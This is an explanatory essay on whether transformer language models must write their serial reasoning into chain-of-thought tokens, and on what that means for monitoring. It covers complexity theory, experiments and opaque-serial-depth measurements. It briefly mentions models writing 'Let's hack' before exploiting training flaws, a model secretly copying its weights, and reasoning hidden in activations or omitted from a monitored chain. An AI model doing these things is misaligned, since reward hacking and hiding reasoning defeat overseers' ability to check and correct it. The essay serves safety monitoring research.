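# Whether language models must put their internal computation into sequential words, and what follows for monitoring and design

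## What does it mean for a model to put its computation into words?

Chain of thought (CoT) is the intermediate text that a large language model writes before its final answer or action. A model asked when a train will arrive, for instance, may write down the distance, the speed and a division before it gives the time. Users first prompted models to think out loud in this way, which made the models more capable. Developers have since built reasoning models, which they train to write at length before answering. Because the text is mostly ordinary language, people also read it to check on the model. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, calls this a fragile opportunity for AI safety.

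The text is only the visible part of the process. To produce each small piece of it, the model's network carries out an enormous number of arithmetic operations, many of them at the same time. Whether the network has to pass its reasoning through those pieces of text, and whether a reader can learn from them what the network did, both depend on how the network works. Nearly all leading models share the same basic network design, called the transformer.

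### From text to the next token

Before a transformer processes text, a separate program cuts the text into tokens, which are often fragments of words. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. The example here is a small model from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. According to its settings on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, it has a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, 28 layers, and 2,048 numbers for each position in the text.

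The network first replaces each token with a vector, a list of 2,048 numbers that it looks up in a table. These vectors then pass through the 28 layers in order. The numbers the network computes along the way are called activations, or hidden states. They change with every input, while the weights, the numbers learned in training, stay the same.

Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, brings in information from elsewhere in the text. For each position, the layer computes a query, a key and a value, each a list of numbers. It compares the query, which works like a search request, with the keys from that position and every earlier one. The better a key matches, the more the layer mixes in the value from that key's position. The second part, the feedforward network, then works on each position separately. The layer adds its results to the vector it received and passes the sum on.

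After the last layer, the network turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities. One run from the input through all the layers to these probabilities is called a forward pass. A sampling step then picks one token according to the probabilities, the program appends it to the text, and the network runs again on the longer text. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (2026) describes this procedure as a loop that stops when the sampled token is a special token that ends the output.

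This same loop produces a chain of thought. The basic mechanism does not separate reasoning from answering. The model runs the loop more times before it reaches the answer, and each token it produces becomes part of the input for the next pass.

### Serial, parallel and linear

In a treasure hunt with ten hiding places, where the note at each place tells you where to find the next, bringing nine friends doesn't help, because nobody can go to the fifth place before someone has read the fourth note. This work is serial, meaning that each step needs the result of the one before. If the organiser instead hands out a list of all ten places at the start, ten people can go to them at once, and the work is parallel. Both hunts take ten visits, but the second has a serial depth of one instead of ten. Serial depth is the length of the longest run of steps in which each step needs the result of the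 one before.

A transformer does both parallel and serial computation. Within a layer, thousands of multiplications can run at the same time, and when the model processes a prompt, each layer can handle all the positions together. But the layers must run in order, because each one needs the output of the layer before it. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) describes the result as vast parallel computation combined with only limited serial computation, except when the model uses chain of thought. A longer prompt adds more parallel computation but no more layers.

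To linearise something is to put its parts into a single order, whether or not they already had one. The term comes from the study of speech, where Levelt (1981), in *The speaker's linearization problem [and Discussion]*, pointed out that speakers can hardly express several propositions at once and so must choose an order for them. Someone describing a flat has to go room by room, although the rooms all exist at the same time. The order can also affect what listeners infer. "She married and became pregnant" leaves a different impression from "she became pregnant and married".

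Levelt was writing about people, and he left open whether the need for a strict order comes from speech or from language in general. Either way, a language model that writes one token at a time has to put what it expresses in a strict order.

### Which way information can travel

When a language model produces a token, it draws on more than the text so far. The KV cache stores the keys and values from earlier positions, and attention at later positions uses them. Hidden state therefore passes from earlier positions to later ones without appearing in the text.

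The restriction concerns the vertical direction. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, state it formally. When the network computes layer ℓ at position *t*, the earlier states within its reach are those at positions *t′* and layers ℓ′ where

*t′* < *t* and ℓ′ < ℓ.

A layer can use what lower layers produced at earlier positions, but not what it or any higher layer produced there. Brown-Cohen and colleagues picture the network as a grid, with text running left to right and layers stacked bottom to top. Every hidden path through a standard transformer goes up or to the right on this grid.

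Suppose that layer 20 of the 28-layer model produces an intermediate result at position 100, and that each further step of the reasoning takes one layer and must combine the latest result with the next token of the text. Layer 21 can take the next step at position 101, layer 22 can take the one after that at position 102, and so on until the reasoning reaches the last layer, layer 28, at position 108. Even if the text runs on for another thousand tokens, this chain of steps cannot continue in the model's hidden activations, because each step must happen one layer higher than the one before.

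Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, illustrate the same restriction with a conversation about a man named Fred, who takes a day off, gets out his fishing pole and drives to the bank. Google's 2025 model Gemini 2.5 Flash first gave advice on footwear for a river bank, but when asked the next question, it replied that Fred would very likely find a cash machine there. Mozer and colleagues connect this mistake to earlier experiments on Google's Gemma 2 9B, in which "bank" was still ambiguous in the shallow layers and was resolved to the river meaning only in deeper ones. In their diagram, this happens at the sixth layer, so layers 1 to 5 at every later position have no access to the resolved meaning. They add that Gemini sometimes answered correctly and that newer models make this mistake much less. The example therefore shows how the restriction can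 cause errors, but it is little evidence of how often it does.

This design helps with training. No layer needs anything from the upper layers at earlier positions, so the hardware can process every position of a training text at the same time. Wang and colleagues observe that the restriction has no such benefit during text generation, because the model has to produce one token at a time anyway.

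In a standard transformer, a result from a higher layer can therefore reach the lower layers only through a token. The final vector from the top layer yields the probabilities, the sampling step picks a token, and that token enters the next forward pass at the bottom. If the intermediate result from the example above is 42 and the model writes "42", all 28 layers can work on it again. The model can also rebuild a result from the earlier text instead of writing it down, but it then uses layers to repeat the same work. Some newer designs, including the one Wang and colleagues propose, also feed activations straight back to the bottom of the network.

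### How much fits through

The token is the only path from a model's later layers back to its earlier ones, and it carries little information. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 151,936 takes log₂ 151,936, or about 17.2, bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) puts typical vocabularies at roughly 32,000 to 256,000 entries, which gives 15 to 18 bits per token. Doubling the vocabulary adds only one bit.

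The vector at the top of the network has 2,048 numbers of 16 bits each, or 32,768 bits in total, about 1,900 times what the token can hold. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, an essay on models that would reason in activations instead of words, notes that the loss happens in two stages. The network first compresses the vector into probabilities over tokens, and the sampling step then discards everything in those probabilities except one choice.

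The sideways route, from each position to later ones, can carry even more. According to the same settings, each layer of the Qwen3 model stores 1,024 numbers of keys and 1,024 of values for every position. Over 28 layers, that makes 57,344 numbers, or 917,504 bits, that later positions can read. The model can therefore pass a lot of information forward without showing it in words, but can send only about 17 bits per token back to the bottom layer.

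These figures compare storage sizes, which could differ greatly from the amount of information the network uses. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) estimated the information in the hidden states of Llama 3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, over 262,144 sentences. At any given layer, the estimate grew as more text came before the token, then levelled off at a fixed value. The vector has the same number of slots however much text comes before it, so counting slots cannot measure how much information it holds.

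Shao and colleagues trained a network to pack four tokens into one vector and unpack them again. Ten numbers were enough to recover the tokens with over 99.9% accuracy, but a slight error in the vector could turn the output into unrelated text. Their workable version used 128 numbers for the same four tokens. Much of a vector's capacity may go to protecting against noise in this way. *the case against continuous chain of thought neuralese* treats the narrowness of tokens as a strength, because choosing one definite token removes small errors and makes large ones visible, so that the model can correct them.

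The 17 bits are also an upper limit, which a token would reach only if all 151,936 tokens were equally likely, and in ordinary language they are not. *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* (2026), which studies how AI agents keep track of a changing situation, calculates that a state of 110 to 281 bits could fit into 7 to 17 tokens. Yet the two plain-language formats in its tests took about twenty tokens for each component of the state. Words that a reader can reliably use take many more tokens than the calculated minimum. But a long chain of thought has thousands of tokens, and around 1,900 could hold one whole vector, if writing one out were ever useful.

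### Three questions and two arguments

Discussions of chain of thought tend to run together three questions that can have different answers.

Written reasoning is necessary if the model could not have reached its answer without it. Korbak and colleagues distinguish this necessity from a propensity to think out loud, which a model may have even on problems it could solve silently. A change in training can remove the propensity even if the architecture stays the same.

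A model's written reasoning is faithful if it states what caused the answer. A model might take its answer from a hint in the prompt and then write a tidy derivation that never mentions the hint. It might also write a true account that omits the factor that mattered most.

Korbak and colleagues grant that a model's need to write out its computation guarantees only that the text contains information the model uses, not that a human can understand it. A model could in principle give its tokens private meanings. They think current models mostly do not, because training on human text leaves them with a strong tendency to use language as people do.

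The tidy derivation above would be readable but neither necessary nor faithful. Reasoning in a private code could be both necessary and faithful even though no one could read it. These properties therefore have to be measured separately. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), for example, scores legibility separately from coverage, which is roughly how much of the reasoning the text contains. A good score on one does not imply a good score on the other.

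Two arguments based on the architecture described above support opposing conclusions. The necessity argument starts from the lack of an internal route from later layers back to earlier ones, and the mismatch argument starts from the contrast between parallel computation and linear text.

According to the necessity argument, a transformer can send a result from its late layers back to its early ones only by writing a token, so a long enough chain of steps that each depend on the last must pass through the text at some point. Because models learn to write from human language, people can by default read whatever reasoning appears there.

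According to the mismatch argument, a sequence of words cannot be a faithful report of the computation that produced the answer, because a network computes along many paths at once and words come one after another.

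## Why would a transformer need to write down intermediate steps?

Korbak and colleagues sum up the necessity argument in what they call the externalised reasoning property. On sufficiently difficult tasks, a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory, a store of intermediate results that it can read back and reason from. People can by default understand what it writes there. The property rests on four premises:

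- A forward pass has bounded serial depth, because the network has a fixed number of layers. Nobody disputes this, though the bound may be generous.
- Some tasks need more serial depth than one pass offers. This is a claim about tasks, and most of the theory below concerns it.
- Tokens are the only route from late layers back to early ones, as they are in a standard transformer.
- The model uses its tokens with roughly their ordinary meaning. This is an observation about models trained on human text, and no theorem supports it.

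Even if all four premises are true, the text may leave out some of the reasoning. Korbak and colleagues warn that on a hard task, the chain of thought might contain only harmless-looking reasoning while the incriminating part stays in the activations.

To apply this argument to safety, they add the premise that the most severe harms require extended reasoning. They think this is likely true of many such harms, such as a model secretly copying its own weights to an outside computer, because these involve planning and avoiding detection. They leave open whether it is true in general. As people trust AI systems with more high-stakes tasks, some harmful actions may require very little reasoning.

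Monitoring can also rely on a model's tendency to think out loud when it doesn't have to, though this is a weaker basis than need. For instance, models have written "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in their training tasks, and Korbak and colleagues concede it is unclear how much of this comes from need and how much from habit. A penalty on long chains of thought could weaken the habit by teaching a model to skip steps, and a model that knows someone reads its reasoning might leave out the revealing parts. If the model needs those steps, it will get the wrong answer without them, although it could still write them in a less readable form.

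### Sorting problems by depth

Whether any task needs written steps is a question for complexity theory, which studies how the work of solving a problem grows with the length of the input, *n*. Theorists model parallel computation with circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates without loops. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if all its inputs are 1. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth, or serial depth, is the length of the longest path from an input to the output.

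Each circuit handles inputs of a single length, so theorists study how size and depth must grow as the input length *n* grows. In the classes below, size may grow polynomially, like *n*² or *n*³, but not exponentially, like 2ⁿ.

| Class | Depth allowed | A problem in the class |
|---|---|---|
| TC0 | Constant, however long the input. The circuit may use majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1 | Adding *n* numbers; sorting |
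| NC1 | Proportional to log *n*, with at most two inputs per gate | Combining *n* rearrangements of five objects |
| P | No separate limit. The class covers whatever an ordinary computer can solve in a polynomial number of steps | Working out the output of any given circuit |

Each class contains the one above it. Most theorists believe each is also strictly larger, but nobody has proved this.

A transformer with a fixed number of layers falls within TC0. A layer mostly multiplies, adds and divides, and its attention adds up values from all earlier positions. A circuit with majority gates can do each of these operations in constant depth, including adding *n* numbers. Each layer therefore corresponds to a fixed number of levels of gates, and a longer text makes the circuit wider without making it deeper.

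This result assumes that the network stores each number with about log *n* bits. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) explains that this is enough precision to represent an average over *n* positions and count from it. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves a tighter limit for networks whose precision stays constant as the text grows. Such networks fall within AC0, which is TC0 without the majority gates, and on long enough inputs they cannot tell whether the number of 1s is odd or even. Constant precision is the more realistic assumption. Meta's Llama 2, for example, uses a 16-bit number format that cannot represent 257.

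### What written steps add

Li and colleagues then proved that a constant-depth transformer can simulate any circuit of *T* gates if it can write about *T* tokens before answering. In their construction, the position embeddings, the numbers that mark each token's place in the sequence, encode how the gates are connected. For each gate, attention retrieves the two input values, the feedforward network computes the output, and the model writes it as a token. That token enters the next pass at the bottom layer, so the model can compute a circuit of any depth even though each pass has a fixed number of layers.

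How much writing down intermediate steps helps a transformer depends on how many steps it writes. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) finds that a chain adds little if its length grows only logarithmically with the input, but adds real power on sequential problems if its length grows linearly. According to the summary in *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026), the same paper shows that transformers with polynomially many steps can solve exactly the problems in P.

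Li and colleagues explain why very short chains don't help. Ten tokens that can each be 0 or 1 allow only 1,024 different chains. A wide circuit can check all of them in parallel and keep the one in which every token matches what the model would have written. If the chain grows logarithmically with input length, the number of possible chains grows only polynomially, so the circuit stays within its size limit and its depth stays constant.

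These theorems show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. Li and colleagues therefore trained small transformers on four tasks. Shallow circuits can compute one of these, modular addition (for example, the remainder of a sum after division by 7). The other three are conjectured to need serial work: combining rearrangements of five objects, squaring a number repeatedly, and working out the output of a random circuit.

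The experiments compared three ways of training models. Some models learned only to give the answer, and others learned to write the intermediate results first. A third group was trained to predict the intermediate results at the input positions but could not write them down and read them back. This third group tests whether writing the steps helps only because the intermediate results give the model more to learn from.

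On the rearrangement task, only models with a chain did well. Models without one mostly scored about 20%, the same as guessing a number from 1 to 5. On repeated squaring, a single layer was enough once the model could write a chain. The chain also helped on the circuit task, especially in shallow networks. On modular addition, shallow networks handled reasonable lengths without a chain but did better with one on long inputs. An example counted as correct only if the model predicted every token of the chain correctly, so the scoring did not favour the chain.

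### Five cups

The rearrangement task is easiest to picture with cups. Five cups, A to E, stand in a row, and someone reads out a list of swaps. The task is to give the final order. For eight swaps, it might go like this:

| Positions swapped | 1, 2 | 2, 3 | 4, 5 | 1, 4 | 3, 5 | 2, 4 | 1, 5 | 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order afterwards | BACDE | BCADE | BCAED | ECABD | ECDBA | EBDCA | ABDCE | ADBCE |

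A model that writes out the order after every swap only has to apply one swap to the last order it wrote. Even a shallow network can do this, and it can continue until it runs out of tokens.

But the swaps can also be combined in pairs. The first two together turn ABCDE into BCADE, and they would shuffle any other five cups in the same way. Nobody has to know where the cups stand beforehand to work this out. So four people could each combine one pair of swaps at the same time, two people could combine the results, and one person could finish:

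| Round | What each group of swaps would do to ABCDE |
|---|---|
| 1 | BCADE, EBCAD, ADEBC, ECBDA |
| 2 | ECABD, CEDBA |
| 3 | ADBCE |

In the last round, CEDBA is an instruction to take the third cup, then the fifth, fourth, second and first. Applying it to ECABD gives ADBCE, the same answer as before. Eight swaps take three rounds, a thousand take ten, and a million take twenty.

Whether the cup task needs many steps depends on the depth available. If one layer could do one round of pairing, a 28-layer model could in principle handle 2²⁸, or about 268 million, swaps without writing anything, while a two-layer model could handle only four. Pairing takes logarithmic depth, which puts the cup problem in NC1. A constant-depth solution would give one for every other problem in NC1, so theorists doubt that one exists. With four cups, however, there is a constant-depth circuit.

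He and colleagues measured how depth affects performance on a close relative of this task, which uses the 60 rearrangements of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce. They trained small models to give the correct running result at every position, without a chain of thought. A two-layer model kept track for about 8 rearrangements, a four-layer model for about 30 and an eight-layer model for about 110. Each model tracked more rearrangements than it had layers, so it was not using a separate layer for each step.

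Four-layer models that wrote a chain were right at every length tested, up to 128 rearrangements. When He and colleagues replaced the finished chain with filler, random tokens or a template, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the same as guessing (1.7%). This is strong evidence that the models used what they wrote. It is weaker evidence that they needed a chain for short inputs, because accuracy also collapsed on inputs of 8 rearrangements, which a four-layer model can learn to handle without one.

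### Problems that resist pairing

Pairing works for cups because five cups have only 120 possible orders, so a combined move takes no more room to write down than a single swap. Pairing does not seem to help with repeated squaring, where you square a number, keep the remainder after dividing by a fixed modulus, and repeat. With a modulus of 77, starting from 3 gives 9, 4, 16 and 25. Two squarings combine into raising to the fourth power, but the obvious way to do that is to square twice. Cryptographers assume that, for a suitably chosen large modulus, even a polynomial number of processors cannot do *n* squarings much faster than doing them one after another.

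The experiment by Li and colleagues did not quite test this assumption. They used prime moduli below 1,000, and for a prime *p* there is a shortcut, which is to first reduce the exponent 2ⁿ modulo *p* − 1. That their models failed without a chain of thought shows only that the shortcut is hard to learn.

The evidence against a highly parallel method is stronger for the circuit value problem, the task of evaluating a given circuit. This problem is P-complete, meaning that every problem in P can be efficiently translated into it. A highly parallel method for it would therefore give one for every problem in P, which most theorists consider very unlikely.

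Researchers use "inherently serial" for both kinds of problem, which can mislead. Li and colleagues apply it to problems that constant-depth circuits cannot solve, which on standard assumptions include the cup problem. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025), in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, reserve it for problems that circuits cannot solve even when depth may grow as a power of log *n*, so the cup problem is parallel by their definition.

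### Why dots don't help

Filler tokens such as dots also lengthen the text, but unlike a written chain, they add only parallel computation. The dots are fixed in advance, so the network can process them all at once, and no dot carries a result from the top of the network back to the bottom. Any computation over the dots still has to finish within the same number of layers.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, show that a slightly idealised fixed-depth transformer with polynomially many blank tokens can solve exactly the problems in TC0. The blanks act as storage space. Suppose a question involves three positions in a text of *n* tokens, such as whether any three numbers sum to zero. With *n*³ blanks, the model has one for every combination and can check them all at the same time.

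The model must repeat some of its layers to solve problems outside TC0. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a transformer with blanks can solve problems such as graph connectivity (determining whether a path joins two points in a network) if it repeats layers a number of times proportional to log *n*. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) found that such results hold across many definitions of a transformer, but depend on its numerical precision and depth.

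Filler dots can still help on a task with some serial structure. If the extra width lets a model finish in three layers what would otherwise take five, the model has two more layers for later steps. Experiments are needed to show whether current models benefit from filler in practice. In theory, no number of dots can replace a chain of thought on a task outside TC0.

### One long chain or many short ones

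Liu and colleagues argue that this limit matters well beyond language models. Their Serial Scaling Hypothesis is that progress on many important problems in machine learning requires more serial computation, not just more parallel computation. They illustrate this with a hard Sudoku, in which each blank depends on others.

The support Liu and colleagues give for the hypothesis varies by field and is strongest for simple simulated worlds. In the cellular automaton Rule 110, each cell in a row updates based on its own state and those of its two neighbours, and predicting a cell many rows later is P-complete. Colliding billiard balls can imitate any computer, so predicting them exactly is at least as hard. For decision-making, Liu and colleagues construct particular problems in which even an approximately optimal choice needs serial computation.

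They claim only that mathematical questions are likely to have serial structure. A school word problem can be drawn as a graph of quantities that depend on one another, which resembles an arithmetic version of the circuit value problem. But the hardness result covers graphs of every size and depth, while a school word problem has a handful of steps, so the resemblance is only suggestive. They also cite data from four mathematics benchmarks, where longer chains did better than a majority vote over several shorter ones at the same total number of tokens.

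In *Let Me Think!*, Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) studied that trade-off. Their models received a graph (a set of points joined by lines) and had to identify which of two target points was connected to a starting point. Under a standard unproved assumption, they showed that a transformer with one chain of polynomial length can always solve this, while a majority vote over polynomially many chains of constant length does barely better than guessing. Each short chain is a shallow computation, and so is counting the votes, which means the whole procedure stays in TC0.

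The exponential gap in the paper's title comes from graphs with a series of junctions, where a short path and a long path both lead to the next junction. A model that cannot look ahead has to guess which to take. Suppose there are *d* junctions and the short and long paths have lengths *l* and 2*l*. A search of slightly more than 2*ld* steps almost always succeeds, while one of slightly less than 1.5*ld* steps is hardly better than chance. Matching the longer search by majority vote over shorter ones takes a number of runs that grows exponentially with *d*. The proof applies to a simplified searcher that looks up one point's neighbours at a time. Mirtaheri and colleagues give reasons to think that transformers behave like this searcher, but they do not prove it.

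On graphs with five stages, a small four-layer model trained to write out a full search, including dead ends, was always right, while one trained to write only the shortest path never produced a valid path in the test. Random guessing at the junctions would find the shortest path once in 768 attempts. Three open models with 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern on a smaller graph. They needed roughly a thousand tokens to beat chance, and with fewer tokens, voting among their answers helped little.

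In another experiment, the researchers repeatedly retrained a small model on only those of its chains that correctly reached a target. On three-stage graphs, the share of valid chains rose from 21% to 92% in four rounds. The chains also grew longer, although length itself was not rewarded, and they included backtracking, which was absent from the original training examples.

Longer chains of reasoning are not always better. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) compared several answers from the same model to the same question. On the mathematics benchmarks, picking the answer with the shortest chain raised accuracy by 2.2 to 15.7 percentage points on average over picking at random, and the longest chains did worst. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found competition problems on which the accuracy of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 rose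 with the length of the chain, peaked and then fell. The theory sets a minimum length, and a chain that runs past it may be a sign that the model's reasoning has gone wrong.

### How much the theorems prove

The central results rest on the unproven assumption that TC0 and NC1 differ. If they turned out to be equal, a constant-depth circuit could solve the cup problem. Theorists have proved without this assumption that AC0 circuits cannot tell odd from even on long inputs, but that result applies only to transformers with constant precision. It also matters little at ordinary lengths. Li and colleagues note that their 16-bit models could count well enough because the sequences were short.

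Most of the theorems also concern the worst case. Shallow circuits may be unable to solve a problem because of a few hard inputs, even though nearly all the inputs people care about are easy. Liu and colleagues add that an approximate answer is often good enough. A proof by He and colleagues goes partly beyond the worst case. It shows that, for their 60 rearrangements, a shallow circuit can do no better than guess on random inputs once the inputs are long enough, again assuming that TC0 and NC1 differ. The proof converts any list of rearrangements into a random one whose answer reveals the answer to the original. If a shallow circuit did even slightly better than chance on random lists, running it on many converted versions of a hard list would recover the right answer. Few problems are known to allow this kind of conversion.

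Another weakness of these results is that they are asymptotic. They describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, but don't establish the input length at which a particular model must start writing down intermediate steps. For a network with dozens of layers, that length could exceed the length of any task it is ever given.

Hardly any of the tasks people give language models have been shown to be serial in either sense. He and colleagues deleted the chains of thought of four open reasoning models on MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, and forced the models to answer immediately. Accuracy fell by 52 to 60 percentage points. The models clearly relied on their text, but nobody knows how well the best possible shallow circuit would do on those problems.

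There is good reason to think that models often write down intermediate steps because they haven't learned to solve the problem without them, rather than because a transformer can't. He et al. gave Qwen3 models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, lists of just four rotations to combine. Without a written chain of thought, no model scored above 3%. They did equally badly on versions of the task that a constant-depth circuit can solve at any length. Small models trained from scratch on one such version also failed to learn the shallow solution. For now, these failures make written reasoning more necessary than the theorems alone would suggest. Better training could remove this extra need, but not the need that the theorems derive from the architecture.

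## How much step-by-step computation fits between two written tokens?

The fixed number of layers limits how many dependent steps fit into one forward pass, but the necessity argument also depends on that limit being fairly low. If a pass had room for a million dependent steps of reasoning, hardly any task would require a model to write out its intermediate steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose measuring the limit by opaque serial depth, which is the length of the longest run of dependent computing steps between one human-readable intermediate result and the next.

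Brown-Cohen and colleagues count units much smaller than layers, which avoids having to define a layer. Counting layers would be simpler, but there is no agreed rule for what counts as one. Google's Gemma 3 models, for instance, rescale their activations several times within each layer, and one could count each rescaling as a separate layer or not count it at all.

### Counting the steps

They treat the network as a circuit in which each wire carries a number, stored with a fixed number of bits. A gate may do one of two things:

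- It may combine two numbers by an operation such as addition, multiplication or taking the larger one. The operation must be associative, meaning that the grouping makes no difference when there are more than two numbers.
- It may apply a function to a single number, provided that the function consists of smooth (strictly, analytic) pieces. One example is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

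Each gate on a path adds one to the path's length. Since a gate takes at most two numbers, the circuit must add a long list in pairs, just as the cup swaps were combined in pairs. Adding *n* numbers therefore takes ⌈log₂ *n*⌉ levels, where the brackets mean rounding up.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the count with a tiny network that has one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output:

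| Part of the network | Steps that must happen in order | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | Multiply by a weight (1), apply ReLU (1) | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | Multiply (1), add four products (2), apply ReLU (1) | 4 |
| Output | Multiply (1), add four products (2) | 3 |

The total depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. The four neurons in a layer run in parallel, so they count only once. With 1,024 neurons in each hidden layer instead of four, each sum would take ten levels instead of two, and the depth would rise only to 25.

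Many different circuits can compute the same function, and some are needlessly deep. The definition therefore takes the shallowest one:

Depth(*f*) = min over circuits *C* of (max over paths *P* in *C* of the length of *P*)

Here *C* ranges over circuits that compute *f* and have size at most polynomial in the number of the network's weights. Without the size limit, a huge table listing the output for every possible input would count as a circuit, and it could make a very deep computation look shallow.

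Finding the shallowest circuit that computes a function is usually hopeless, but any circuit that computes it gives an upper bound on the minimum depth, and the network's code describes one. All the figures below are upper bounds of this kind, so the true depths could be lower.

To analyse a whole response, we can treat it as one large circuit made of many copies of the network, with each copy's output feeding the later ones. The prompt and the final output always count as nodes that people can read, and in an ordinary language model so does every token of the chain of thought. The opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path between two readable nodes that doesn't pass through another readable node. In a standard transformer, no such path is longer than one forward pass, however long the response is.

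### What the count gives for real models

Brown-Cohen and colleagues worked out bounds for the Gemma 3 family by hand and wrote a program that calculates them from a model's code. The results are for the longest text each model supports, about 32,000 tokens for the smallest and 128,000 for the others.

| Model | Layers | Bound by hand | Bound from the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 | 5,728 |
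| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 | 7,958 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 | 11,268 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 | 14,856 |

In the 1B model, 22 of the 26 layers attend to only the last 512 tokens, and each has a depth of 169. Attention accounts for 71, four rescalings for 68, the feedforward network for 28, and adding the results back to the vector for 2. The other four layers attend to the whole text and have a depth of 181 each. Converting a token to the first vector and the last vector to scores adds 48, which brings the total to 4,490. Doubling the length of the text would add only 8.

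These thousands of steps are single additions and multiplications, each far smaller than a step of reasoning. If every step of reasoning took a whole layer, the 1B model would have room for 26. But the number of reasoning steps per layer isn't fixed. The small models that He and colleagues trained on rearrangements tracked several rearrangements per layer.

The program overestimates the hand-calculated bounds by about 28%, mostly because it follows the code as written. Suppose a network multiplies six pairs of numbers, adds up the products and then adds a constant. The program counts one level for the multiplications, three for the sum and one for the constant. A person would notice that the constant can join the sum as a seventh term without adding a level. But the program takes seconds to check a new design, which can take several hours by hand.

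Brown-Cohen and colleagues also ran the program on a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model contains many feedforward networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. This model had 91 billion parameters and used 11 billion per token. The program calculated a depth of 4,096, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. They concluded that mixture-of-experts models are probably shallower than dense models, which use all their parameters for every token.

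The two figures are not directly comparable because the mixture-of-experts model had 28 layers and a 512-token sequence, while Gemma 3 12B had 48 layers and a 128,000-token sequence. Scaling Gemma's figure down to 28 layers gives about 6,600, and this adjustment alone removes roughly two-thirds of the gap.

Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, ran the same program on the newer Gemma 4 models and got the opposite order. A mixture-of-experts model with 26 billion parameters scored 21,235, and a dense one with 31 billion scored 13,750. But the first figure is inflated because the code sorts tokens by expert for efficiency and later restores their order. The program counts this sorting as depth, even though the model's output does not depend on it. Neither comparison settles whether mixture-of-experts models are shallower, but one reason to expect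 so is that they let developers add parameters without adding layers.

### How depth grows in other designs

Because the exact figures matter less when one design is hundreds of times deeper than another, Brown-Cohen and colleagues also worked out how depth grows with the number of layers *L*, the number of tokens *T* and the number of values *D* in each vector. The notation O(…) means "at most proportional to" for large values.

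| Design | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Standard transformer | O(*L*(log *T* + log *D*)) |
| Recurrent network | O((*L* + *T*) log *D*) |
| Continuous latent chain of thought, with *T*cot steps | O(*L* · *T*cot · (log *T* + log *D*)) |
| Persistent opaque memory | No bound in terms of *L*, *T* and *D* |
| Token-based text diffusion | Depth of one pass |

In the transformer, a chain of computation that doesn't pass through a written token can go through at most *L* layers. Each layer sums numbers across a vector of length *D*, which takes about log *D* sequential steps, and across a text of *T* tokens, which takes about log *T*.

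A recurrent network updates a hidden state from one token to the next, so each step to the right on the grid of layers and positions depends on the step before it. A path of dependent steps still cannot go down, but it can take up to *T* steps to the right as well as *L* steps up. With 28 layers and 100,000 tokens, the longest path is about 100,000 steps instead of 28.

A model with a continuous latent chain of thought feeds its final vector back into the bottom layer instead of writing a token. If people cannot read these vectors, the hidden path can pass through the whole network again at every step, so its length is the number of layers times the number of latent steps. With 28 layers and 1,000 latent steps, the path is 28,000 layers long.

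Opaque memory extends the path beyond a single response. A model could read a stored vector, work on it and store the result, then do the same in the next conversation. The path can then continue for as long as people use the system, so the number of layers and the length of the text no longer limit it.

A text diffusion model drafts many tokens at once and revises the whole draft over several passes. If only tokens carry over from one pass to the next and people can read every draft, the longest chain of hidden computation is a single pass, however many times the model revises.

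### A rule for what counts as readable

All of this depends on which nodes one marks as readable, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave that choice to the user. They suggest checking whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the node, or asking what training optimised the node to do. At Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, turned the question about training into a set of rules. A node counts as readable if it meets three conditions:

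- The model started out with training that taught it to produce human-understandable material at that node. Code and images count, as does text from another model's chain of thought.
- Nobody has since enlarged the set of possible outputs, for example with invented tokens or continuous vectors.
- Nobody has modified the model to treat the tokens as a different kind of data, such as a code for its own activations.

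The rules also exclude training that passes error signals backwards through the node, because this treats a token as a quantity that can be adjusted slightly. Developers can apply all these rules before training starts, using only the design and the training plan.

Their variant, which they call NLS depth, also allows more powerful gates, each of which can compute any function of two 32-bit values. A circuit may have at most 10²⁶ gates. They prefer this cap to a polynomial limit because a polynomial limit has a clear meaning only for a family of ever larger networks.

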